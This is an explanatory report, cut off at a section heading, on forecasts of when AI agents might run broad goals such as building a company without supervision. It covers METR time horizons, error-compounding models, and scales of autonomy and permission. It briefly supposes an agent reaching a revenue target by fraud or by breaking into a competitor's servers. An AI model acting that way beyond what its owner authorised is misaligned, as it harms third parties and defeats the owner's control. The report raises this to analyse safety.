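# How many breakthroughs separate today's AI from agents that can be given a broad goal and left alone

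## What is being counted

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, using the result of each to choose the next. Most agents on sale today run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and use tools. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, software engineering made up nearly half of agent activity, while customer service, sales and finance each made up no more than a few per cent. These are mostly jobs with a clear end, and a human appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions.

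A broad goal, such as "build a profitable company", states the outcome wanted but not the steps, the sub-goals or a ready test of success. Nobody can yet give an agent that goal, leave it alone for a year and count on it to have built the company. Forecasters disagree about what is missing. Some think more of the present engineering will be enough, others that the field needs one new invention, and others that it needs several. The timing of inventions is less predictable than that of engineering, so the number still needed has a large effect on when such agents might arrive.

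*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers test AI agents, found no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic describes them as LLMs that direct their own processes and use of tools. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists seven definitions. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, including a thermostat. The agents in dispute can do much more than a thermostat, mostly because of the language model inside them.

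### How a language model becomes an agent

An LLM by itself only produces text. It computes which word or word fragment is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. To let it take actions, a developer wraps it in a harness, software that gives the model tools, manages the text it receives, and runs it in a loop.

1. The harness sends the model a text containing the goal, a description of the tools and a record of what has happened so far.
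2. The model produces more text, part of which may be a request in a fixed format to use a tool: run this search, send this e-mail, execute this program.
3. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the record.
4. The harness sends the longer record back to the model, and the loop goes round again until the model produces a final answer or the run hits a limit on time or money.

More elaborate harnesses run several models at once or have one model check another's work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can make a very different agent depending on the tools and environment a developer gives it.

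This loop makes long jobs difficult because the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) normally stay fixed while the agent works, and its context (the text it can take in at one time) is finite. Anything the agent learns in its first month is therefore available in the fifth only as text, either because it is still in the context or because the harness saved it elsewhere and retrieves it at the right moment.

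### One goal as an example

Suppose someone gives an agent some starting money and tells it to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue. No human sets sub-tasks, corrects errors or approves steps until the result is in. The agent can still deal with customers, tax officials and contractors who take its orders, but if it hired an experienced chief executive and let her run everything, it would have handed the job to a human. The example is useful for what the job demands, but failing at it proves little about an agent, since few people could do it either.

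The agent has to choose its own sub-goals. The instruction doesn't specify whether to sell software or shoes, and either choice breaks down into hiring, pricing and supply, which compete for the same money and have to happen in a workable order. On the 0-to-5 scale of goal complexity that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose, balancing and sequencing many sub-goals is level 4. Only level 5 includes interpreting an underspecified objective, which the company also requires.

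The agent also has to learn the business. Most of what it needs to know by the second year won't be in its training data, such as which supplier ships late, why a product failed in one region, or what a particular customer means by "soon". Ajeya Cotra argued in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that agents at the time lagged humans at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. She thought this was why they did worse than humans on long open-ended projects while beating experts at one-shot tasks, and she doubted that a better harness alone would fix it.

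Errors are a further difficulty, especially those that take a long time to show. A broken program prints an error message, but a price set 10% too low keeps customers happy, so the mistake is easy to miss. Revenue is a test of an established company but of very little before that, so the agent has to judge for itself whether a firm with no sales in its third month is on course or has failed.

The agent also has to keep to the goal for months. Lassiter and Bent call this temporal coherence and treat it as separate from autonomy and goal-directed behaviour. It requires the system's memory, context and intent to stay consistent with one another. In an LLM agent the problem is partly mechanical, because the harness repeatedly condenses the record, and the reasons for an early decision are lost if any condensed version omits them.

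Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, give some idea of what humans supply at present. Anthropic sorted the reasons the agent stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to ask for missing credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. People who interrupted it most often did so to supply technical context or corrections. The shares are rough because Claude did the sorting and the data are from late 2025 and early 2026. If left alone, the agent would have to settle the first three kinds of question by itself. Its owner would have to deal with the requests for access and approval, nearly a quarter of the total, in advance.

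### Generality, breadth and supervision

People who describe agents as "more autonomous" tend to conflate three scales: how many kinds of task an agent can do, how broad its goal is, and how little supervision it gets. An agent can easily rank high on one scale and low on another. A chatbot can discuss contract law, bread and Bulgarian verbs, but each request is narrow and a person reads each reply. A driverless taxi works without a person at the wheel, but it can only carry passengers. An LLM asked to plan a start-up has a broad goal, but it is closely supervised if the founder approves every move.

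*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents only on supervision, according to the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An observer can only read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The paper's examples at this level include Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, so an agent can reach the top of the scale without doing anything outside a game.

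*An Alternative Way to Forecast AGI* (shash42, 2025), a pseudonymous post, distinguishes instead between generality, agency (planning and carrying out a long chain of actions) and intelligence (learning new skills from few experiences). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across the range of mental work. Running a company requires a high level on every one of these scales, because such a broad goal also requires generality to deal with law, accounts, advertising and staff. But progress on one scale is weak evidence of progress on the others. An agent that works through the night on a well-specified programming job shows a lot of progress in working without supervision, but hardly any in handling broad goals.

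### Able to finish, safe to leave

An agent that could build the company alone might still be unsafe to leave alone, because it could reach the revenue target by fraud or by breaking into a competitor's servers. To be safe to leave alone, it must also stay within what the owner authorised.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the oil company ExxonMobil, uses this distinction to rate agents on two five-level scales. One covers what an agent can do, up to running entire operations independently, and the other covers what an organisation allows it to do. Capability limits how much permission an agent can be given, but a capable agent may be given less, just as a competent employee may still need a signature. At the fourth level of permission, humans state the goal, the criteria for success and the limits beforehand, and don't approve individual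 steps. Mistakes then come more often from a badly stated goal than from bad execution. At the fifth, humans only set policies. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at the lower three levels of permission. The billion-dollar company needs at least the fourth, but a broad goal leaves out most of the criteria for success that this level requires.

How long people let an agent run is a poor measure of what it can do. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this smooth increase as a sign that growing trust and more ambitious use played a part alongside ability. Time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, reflect only ability.

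Most lists of missing breakthroughs cover what an agent needs to finish a task, but not what would make it safe to leave alone. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) compares models with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, from mathematics to auditory processing, and staying within limits is not one of them. shash42 calls safety extremely important but sets it aside. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are the exception, and they doubt that anyone should want full autonomy unless the system is contained, robustly aligned with its owner's aims and limited in its capabilities. An agent that is safe to leave alone might need an advance that nobody has listed.

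### Three sizes of advance

Khoja and Hiscott sort advances into three grades, and the grades make a usable vocabulary even for people who reject their conclusions.

Ordinary engineering is progress from more compute, data and training environments, and from incremental refinement of known methods. For example, models at a fixed level of performance become cheaper and faster. Although the methods are ordinary, the results can add up to very large gains over a few years.

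A standard breakthrough is a new method about as important as the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in 2024. Reasoning models are LLMs trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to work through a problem at length before answering. In RL, a model tries different actions, and those that lead to reward become more likely. For a mathematics problem, the model can receive a reward simply for a correct final answer.

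A paradigm shift reshapes the field, as the pretrained transformer did. The transformer, a network design introduced in 2017, relates each part of a text directly to other parts, however far apart they are. Pretraining means training the network on a vast amount of text before choosing a specific use for it. Developers had built separate systems for translation, summarising and answering questions, but could now adapt one model to all three.

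### Telling one advance from two

Each grade is based on comparison with an example, and people disagree about how many advances an example contains. Reasoning models are the best case to consider. From the outside, they looked like one advance. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that did far better than its predecessors on hard mathematics and programming, and within months OpenAI's competitors had similar models.

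From inside the field, the reasoning models looked more like an accumulation of earlier advances than a single breakthrough. By 2022 researchers knew that a model does better at arithmetic if it writes out its steps. In the same year, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recount, Zelikman and colleagues improved a language model's reasoning by training it further on its own successful attempts, a method close to the one later used for reasoning models. RL is decades older than either. All of this needed a strong pretrained model, because RL strengthens whatever earns reward and has nothing to work with if the model never reaches a right answer. On this view, the reasoning models were ordinary engineering on top of pretraining, done well and at the right time. The transformer can be described the same way, since its central mechanism, attention, had already been used in machine translation for about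 three years.

If breakthroughs are counted by ingredients, hardly anything qualifies, and the answer "none are missing" is true by definition. For a forecast, it is more useful to ask whether developers can build such agents by doing more of what they already do or must wait for somebody to make a new combination work. By that test, reasoning models probably count as one advance, though it's a close call because several of the pieces were already available. The agent loop is an even closer call. A basic loop takes very little code, but there would be no LLM agents without it, so it could be counted as zero or one. In a discussion under the forecasting post *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, one commenter expected the full automation of AI research work to need some qualitatively new components, but perhaps nothing that would look like much more of a breakthrough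 than putting LLMs inside a loop.

Sources also differ on how big a breakthrough is. The slow scenario in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* has agents waiting for breakthroughs "on the scale of transformers and reasoning models", as if the two were the same size, while Khoja and Hiscott put them in different grades. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, allows a paradigm shift to be as big as either the LLM or deep learning. Deep learning is the whole practice of training many-layered networks, and LLMs are one product of it.

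Gaps are no easier to count than the advances that might close them. A gap here is an ability that a broad goal requires and that present agents lack or have only unreliably. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* suggests that "sample efficiency", learning from few examples, is a crude label for a mix of abilities. Learning to drive in a few dozen hours, picking up a new job and spotting the trick in a mathematical problem may have little in common, in which case one gap is really several. The number can also shrink. In the discussion under the forecasting post, one participant listed four things that LLMs were stubbornly bad at: innovation, reliability, problems that fit no template, and getting further by working longer. Another reduced the four gaps to two, though neither participant had produced a new fact. The reply argued that reliability and working longer both depended on missing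 "agency skills", such as planning and noticing when one is stuck, that innovation might as well, and that models did badly on unfamiliar problems because they had trained on them less.

Two people who both answer "one" may disagree more deeply than someone who answers "one" and someone who answers "none". Khoja and Hiscott grade each gap separately and conclude that one standard breakthrough is needed, in continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after deployment without loss of earlier skills. Someone who thinks LLMs are the wrong kind of system also answers "one", but means a replacement for LLMs. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists continual learning as one of six problems. Most of these writers are counting the breakthroughs needed for AGI, a slightly different target from the unsupervised company, but their answers still apply here. The answers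 fall into four groups.

| Answer | What the company is waiting for | Size |
|---|---|---|
| None | Better and more reliable versions of present agents | Ordinary engineering |
| One added ability | Learning on the job, added to an LLM | One standard breakthrough |
| One new learning method | A different way of learning, in place of the LLM's | One paradigm shift |
| Several | Separate solutions to separate problems, such as hierarchical planning (planning in large steps that break into smaller ones) and continual learning | Two or more advances, of either of the larger grades |

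## The view that present methods are enough

People who think no breakthroughs are needed claim that the methods behind today's agents will produce agents that can run a company, given more compute, better tools and more practice. They don't claim that today's agents could do so. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, makes the fullest recent case for this view in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026.

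The article credits recent progress to larger pretraining runs, RL that teaches models to reason, longer thinking time on each problem, and better harnesses. All of these depend on compute, and the amount used in training has grown more than fourfold a year. Better algorithms make each unit of compute go about three times as far each year, so the "effective" amount grows about twelvefold a year. If that continued until around 2028, a developer could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. That is the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and GPT-2, released in 2019, could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs. The algorithmic gains come mostly from small, frequent inventions, so they still count as ordinary engineering.

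### Unhobbling

This view's best-known term, "unhobbling", comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It means removing handicaps such as a model's inability to write out its working in mathematics. Aschenbrenner thought the chatbots of 2024 had several others. They couldn't use a computer as an office worker does, knew nothing about the company they were helping, and had no practice at staying on one problem for long. He expected developers to fix these within a few years and end up with something like a remote colleague.

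On tools and practice, events have mostly supported this view. 80,000 Hours compares GPT-4 to a clever new colleague who answers a question or two and then leaves the company. OpenAI called 2025 the "year of agents", and by December many people were mocking the phrase, but a few months later many software engineers found coding agents extremely useful. The programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that agents would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. His comments are impressions rather than measurements, but they carry some weight because he had been publicly sceptical of agents.

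The gaps at the company look manageable if closing them is a matter of unhobbling. An agent that forgets why it dropped a supplier needs better records, and one that keeps stopping for credentials needs access. Whether notes and longer contexts can substitute for learning on the job is a separate dispute. But the term is so broad that almost any advance can be called unhobbling afterwards, even the reasoning models.

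### Walls that fell

Much of the confidence behind this view comes from wrong predictions that AI would fail or stall. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said a model would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves the object on it. He thought even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't know it. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-3.5 could answer questions about this with some consistency within months, and GPT-4 could do so easily. In 2024 many people thought progress had stalled, shortly before the first reasoning models appeared.

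Optimists have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025, one optimist forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saturated the hardest tier in September 2026.

This record is good evidence against treating a present failure as permanent. It is weaker evidence that no breakthrough is needed, because the past failures weren't all overcome in the same way. Bigger and better-trained models of the same kind could answer the table question, but success on hard mathematics came after a standard breakthrough, the reasoning models.

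80,000 Hours argues that whenever one source of progress has run short, researchers have found another, roughly every one or two years, with deeper advances such as the transformer every ten years or so. It expects at least one new source by 2030. That is closer to predicting that one or two breakthroughs are needed and will arrive on schedule than to predicting that none are needed. The difference hardly matters to someone extrapolating the trend, because the trend already includes the effect of past advances. But for the same reason, you can't use the trend to work out how many advances are still missing.

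### Anthropic's dates

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science and technology office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described such a system as taking on tasks of hours, days or weeks and doing them as a smart employee would, asking for clarification where necessary. That is close to an agent that can be given a broad goal and left alone, except that an agent left alone would have nobody to ask for clarification.

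*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical Redwood Research post from late 2025, made Anthropic's forecast testable by working backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. It concluded that by September 2026 agents would have to succeed more than half the time at engineering tasks that take a decent engineer many months. This schedule was Redwood's reconstruction, not Anthropic's own. The post gave the forecast about a 6% chance, mainly because the existing trend suggested that by the end of 2026 agents would complete only 16-hour tasks 50% of the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time.

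METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, credited a model with a time horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026. Progress was therefore more than half a year ahead of the sceptical trend line but still far behind Redwood's schedule. Reported productivity gains, however, were larger than the schedule predicted. It had research engineers only five times faster by September, while Anthropic employees who used the company's strongest unreleased model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive with it, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews. Redwood would call the forecast clearly wrong if AI systems obviously can't do this kind of work by the start of July 2027.

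### How METR measures a time horizon

Both sides of that argument measured progress in time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. The original suite had 170 tasks, which took humans between one second and 16 hours.
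2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
3. It puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task, then checks the runs for cheating.
4. It fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the model's chance of success for each length of task, with length on a logarithmic scale. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

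The fitted curve gives the probability of success as p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half) and b sets how steeply success falls. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer if b is small, but if b is large the model does nearly everything below its horizon and nearly nothing above it.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster. An agent's odds of success also vary among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. In METR's analysis of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

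The human timings also come from people with little or no background in the project. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who knew the code might need much less time.

### The series up to late 2026

Lee (2026) gives the main data points of the series in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could do tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 about 3 hours in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

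The warning is needed because the method relies on tasks both shorter and longer than a model's horizon. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the data can't determine the length at which its success rate falls. This was already true of Opus 4.6, for which METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. "At least 16 hours" is therefore a lower limit on what Mythos could do with tasks like these, and the measured gap between one recent model and the next means little.

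In November, METR published a new evaluation with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America, relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

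Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that it had been about seven months since 2019 and may have shortened in 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger task suite and got 89 days for the period since 2024. 80,000 Hours uses four months, a reasonable middle figure for the recent period.

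These rates are more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings, and no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time. The public data don't allow a test of this.

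### From two working days to a working year

Sixteen hours is two working days. If the horizon doubles every d months, going from a horizon of h to one of H takes d × log₂(H/h) months. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or 7 doublings.

| Doubling time | Months to a working month | Months to a working year |
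|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 | 20 |
| 4 months | 14 | 28 |
| 7 months | 24 | 49 |

If the length of tasks that agents complete 50% of the time doubles every four months from May 2026, agents would reach month-long tasks in July 2027 and year-long tasks in September 2028. 80,000 Hours gets later dates because it starts from the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, which it puts at three hours in September 2026. A working month is 5.8 doublings longer, so agents would reach it in the second half of 2028, and multiyear tasks a year or two after that. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the projected dates by about a year.

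A working year is also a low estimate of the work the company needs. A firm with a hundred employees uses 200,000 human hours in a year, which is 13.6 doublings from 16 hours. METR wouldn't count all of that as one task, because it excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour problems, for example, are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of a company's work, such as answering customers, splits this way, but its pricing, hiring and product decisions depend on one another. The company's length as a single task depends on how much of its work is interdependent, which nobody has measured.

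One reason to expect the trend line to bend is that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same difficulty for an AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1, which may account for part of the acceleration in 2024. It can't account for all of it, because going from o1's 40 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours took only 14 months, a doubling every three and a half months. Even if Opus 4.6's time horizon is 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time is under five months.

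Slower growth in the inputs is a bigger worry. RL used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024, and 80,000 Hours says it now takes the majority. Developers could increase RL compute very fast while it was small, but from now on it can grow only as fast as total training compute. 80,000 Hours also expects growth in that total to slow after about 2028, as chip factories and power supplies reach their limits. The extrapolation reaches the tasks relevant to this report at roughly the same time.

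Other people expect horizons to double faster over time. One reason is that an agent that can handle a month-long task may already have learned most of what a year-long task requires. Another is that AI may take over more of the research. Redwood accepted that such acceleration was possible but doubted that it would start at horizons of a few hours.

### Compounding errors

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that horizons at a 50% success rate are a poor measure of reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that Mythos has "broken" METR's chart only at that rate, which nobody would accept from an engineer. The same tasks still leave room for improvement at 80%, and more at 95%.

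One worry about long tasks is that small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 20 steps without error 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 82% of the time. 80,000 Hours treats this as a reason for optimism, because a modest gain in reliability can turn a useless agent into a useful one. But longer tasks require higher reliability. At 99% per step, an agent completes 1,000 steps without error about 0.004% of the time, and it would need 99.98% per step to get back to 82%.

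Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned the worry into a model. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, with the minutes measured in human time. Success then decays like a radioactive element, and the 50% horizon h is the half-life:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing each day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. So an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't necessarily do a 16-hour one, even if the longer task is just two eight-hour tasks in a row.

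With a 50% horizon h of 16 hours, an agent's chance of finishing a task that takes a working month (167 hours) is 2^(−167/16), or about 0.07%. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of 0.32h, or about five hours. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of h, or 14 minutes. So after the 50% horizon reaches a working month, it has to double six more times before the agent can do month-long tasks with 99% reliability. That would take two more years at four months per doubling. Ord estimated about four years, using the original doubling time of seven months.

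The model's prediction is easy to check because METR reports both horizons. The figures below are METR's, measured on its original suite. Ord gives the pair for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025) relays the pairs for o3 and GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio (the half-life model predicts 0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
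| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

Every ratio is lower than the half-life model predicts. Under that model, Opus 4.5 should have completed 93-minute tasks 80% of the time, but it reached that success rate only on 27-minute tasks. A success curve that falls earlier than predicted but still passes through 50% at the same task length must fall more slowly afterwards. Agents are therefore less dependable on short tasks than the half-life model predicts, and more capable on long ones.

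A reanalysis by Hamilton (2026) found this pattern in every model. Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The half-life model is the case where k is 1. When k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton's estimates of k for recent models lay between 0.6 and 0.9, and the estimate for humans was 0.37. Because of this analysis, Ord abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026, and took a k of about 0.6 as typical for agents.

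The choice of curve matters a lot for long tasks. The table below applies each formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. For METR's logistic curve, it uses the slope that fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio (b = 1).

| Curve | 80% horizon | Success on a working month | Success on a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life (k = 1) | 5 h 9 min | 0.07% | effectively zero |
| Weibull, typical agent (k = 0.6) | 2 h 25 min | 6% | 0.0004% |
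| METR's logistic (b = 1) | 4 h | 9% | 0.8% |
| Weibull, human-like (k = 0.37) | 45 min | 19% | 1.6% |

According to all four, such an agent can't be left with a year's work, but their estimates for a month's work differ by a factor of more than 200, and it's impossible to tell from the data which is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven language models and the logistic curve for seven others, because the two nearly coincide in the middle, where most of the data are. They differ much more at the extremes, where Ord notes that the 99% horizon under the Weibull is a twentieth of the logistic's figure.

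The falling risk also makes high reliability harder to reach. With k = 0.6, the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of h, so an owner who wants 99% reliability on month-long tasks would wait for about ten further doublings after the 50% horizon reaches a month, instead of six. Under the revision, a particular owner is less likely to be able to count on an agent to complete a very long job, even though it is more likely that some agent somewhere will complete one.

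The steady fall of the ratio in the first table may be partly noise. Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have a much lower k, closer to the human value, which would have explained the gap between its two horizons. But Hamilton's estimate was close to those for the other models, which Ord found puzzling. The fall also doesn't continue with Mythos. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos's 80% horizon at four hours, a quarter of the 16 hours that METR could confirm.

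### Catching mistakes

Defenders of present methods reply that the compounding argument treats every error as fatal. Agents increasingly notice and correct their mistakes, as people do. METR's original paper credited the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model in early 2025 with a simple form of RL, the model began to backtrack when its reasoning went wrong, without being taught to. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. An agent could hardly finish such a task without correcting errors along the way.

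The most extreme example comes from mathematics. OpenAI said its models produced over 100 billion tokens (word fragments) in reaching their announced solution to a Millennium Prize problem, which 80,000 Hours converts to about a thousand years of human thinking. A process that couldn't recover from mistakes would have been very unlikely to get that far. But mistakes are unusually easy to repair in mathematics, because checking a proof exposes a bad step and an abandoned attempt wastes only compute.

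The falling risk of failure may show that agents overcome problems as they go, as Hamilton believes, but the same curve would appear if agents never repaired anything. If some tasks suit a model and others don't, the model fails early on the unsuitable ones and the suitable ones remain. The average risk then falls with length, even though the risk within each task never changes. Ord raised this possibility in his first paper, and METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of tasks and always failed on another third, which suggests that tasks do differ considerably in this way. The human figure has a similar problem, because it pools people of different ability. So k by itself is weak evidence for or against error repair.

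If the gap between 0.6 and 0.37 is real, it is a problem for the view that scale is enough. Newer models had a lower overall failure rate than older ones, and by early 2026 GPT-5 and Opus were close to the human level on this measure. But k did not clearly improve in more capable models. Hamilton tentatively suggests that bigger models make fewer errors without getting better at recovering as a task goes on, and that developers may have to train for recovery specifically. He warns against relying on this because the older models failed so early that their curves are hard to fit. Even if the pattern holds, it doesn't show that a breakthrough is needed. A falling error rate lengthens the horizon whatever k is, though a long tail of failures on jobs that look easy would remain.

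A METR experiment that measured progress against money spent gives a less favorable picture of agents' persistence. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR set six models to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each could spend up to $10,000 per run. Human contributors need about $2,500 of work for each 1% of extra speed, a figure METR calls very uncertain, and most of their time goes into ideas that fail. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The budget above which human work became better value was at most $3,300. The agents had enough feedback, since the contest measures progress perfectly, but they seem to have run out of good ideas.

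### Scored tasks and broad goals

An agent can fix a mistake only if it has some sign that something went wrong. It usually gets one in METR's suite, because when a program can score a task at the end, the agent can often test its work along the way. An agent running a company gets far fewer such signs. If it sets a price 10% too low, for example, nothing may show that the price is wrong.

METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work, and *Against the METR graph*, a critique by Nathan Witkin, quotes its list of the differences. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for value judgements. None of the tasks involves other agents, few involve a scarce resource, and very few penalise a single mistake. The company's agent would face almost all the conditions these tasks lack, since it has competitors, a limited bank balance and contracts it can't take back. Witkin goes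 too far, though, in concluding that the benchmark indicates almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. An agent that couldn't do the well-specified pieces of a job couldn't do the whole job, and agents now do many more of those pieces than they did two years ago.

The better defence is that agents do worse on messy work but improve on it just as fast. METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its suite, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. But 80,000 Hours points out that the rate of progress on the messier tasks was similar. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and also found exponential growth there, from very different starting points. If that holds for running a business,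 a low starting point only delays the result, and each factor of ten adds 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the recent pace.

80,000 Hours also explains how RL could extend to fields such as business strategy, where the reward is slow and ambiguous. Judging a strategy is easier than inventing one, so one model can supply the reward by grading another's attempts. Some of the skill learned on checkable problems also carries over, as when o1 got better at legal reasoning apparently without training aimed at it. The article concludes that this works "at least a bit" outside checkable fields. It says the strongest case against fast progress is that AI could become superhuman at defined tasks but remain weak at ill-defined ones that depend on a lot of context.

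The November evaluation is relevant to the judging half of that mechanism. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. These are only two tasks, and both are about as hard to score automatically as METR could make them. Still, if a model judges arguments poorly, other models trained on its grades of strategies will also learn its mistakes.

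The most relevant numbers are the success rates OpenAI and Google have published for agents on their researchers' actual work. Naam calculates from them that agents reach 80% reliability on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured, since an expert who knows the project may finish a task in a tenth of the time METR's contractors would need. Even after a full tenfold correction for this difference, the tasks agents can complete reliably in real work are a quarter to a third as long as the benchmark-based estimates.

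A short horizon on real work wouldn't matter much if it grew as fast as the horizon on METR's suite. Going from 16 minutes to a working month takes 9.3 doublings, or about three years if the horizon doubles every four months and nearly five and a half if it doubles every seven. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Four months is a short period to judge a trend by, and both OpenAI's methods and the work its researchers hand over have been changing. Still, the view that present methods are enough depends more on how fast the horizon grows on real work than on the next record on METR's suite.

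## One missing ability: learning on the job

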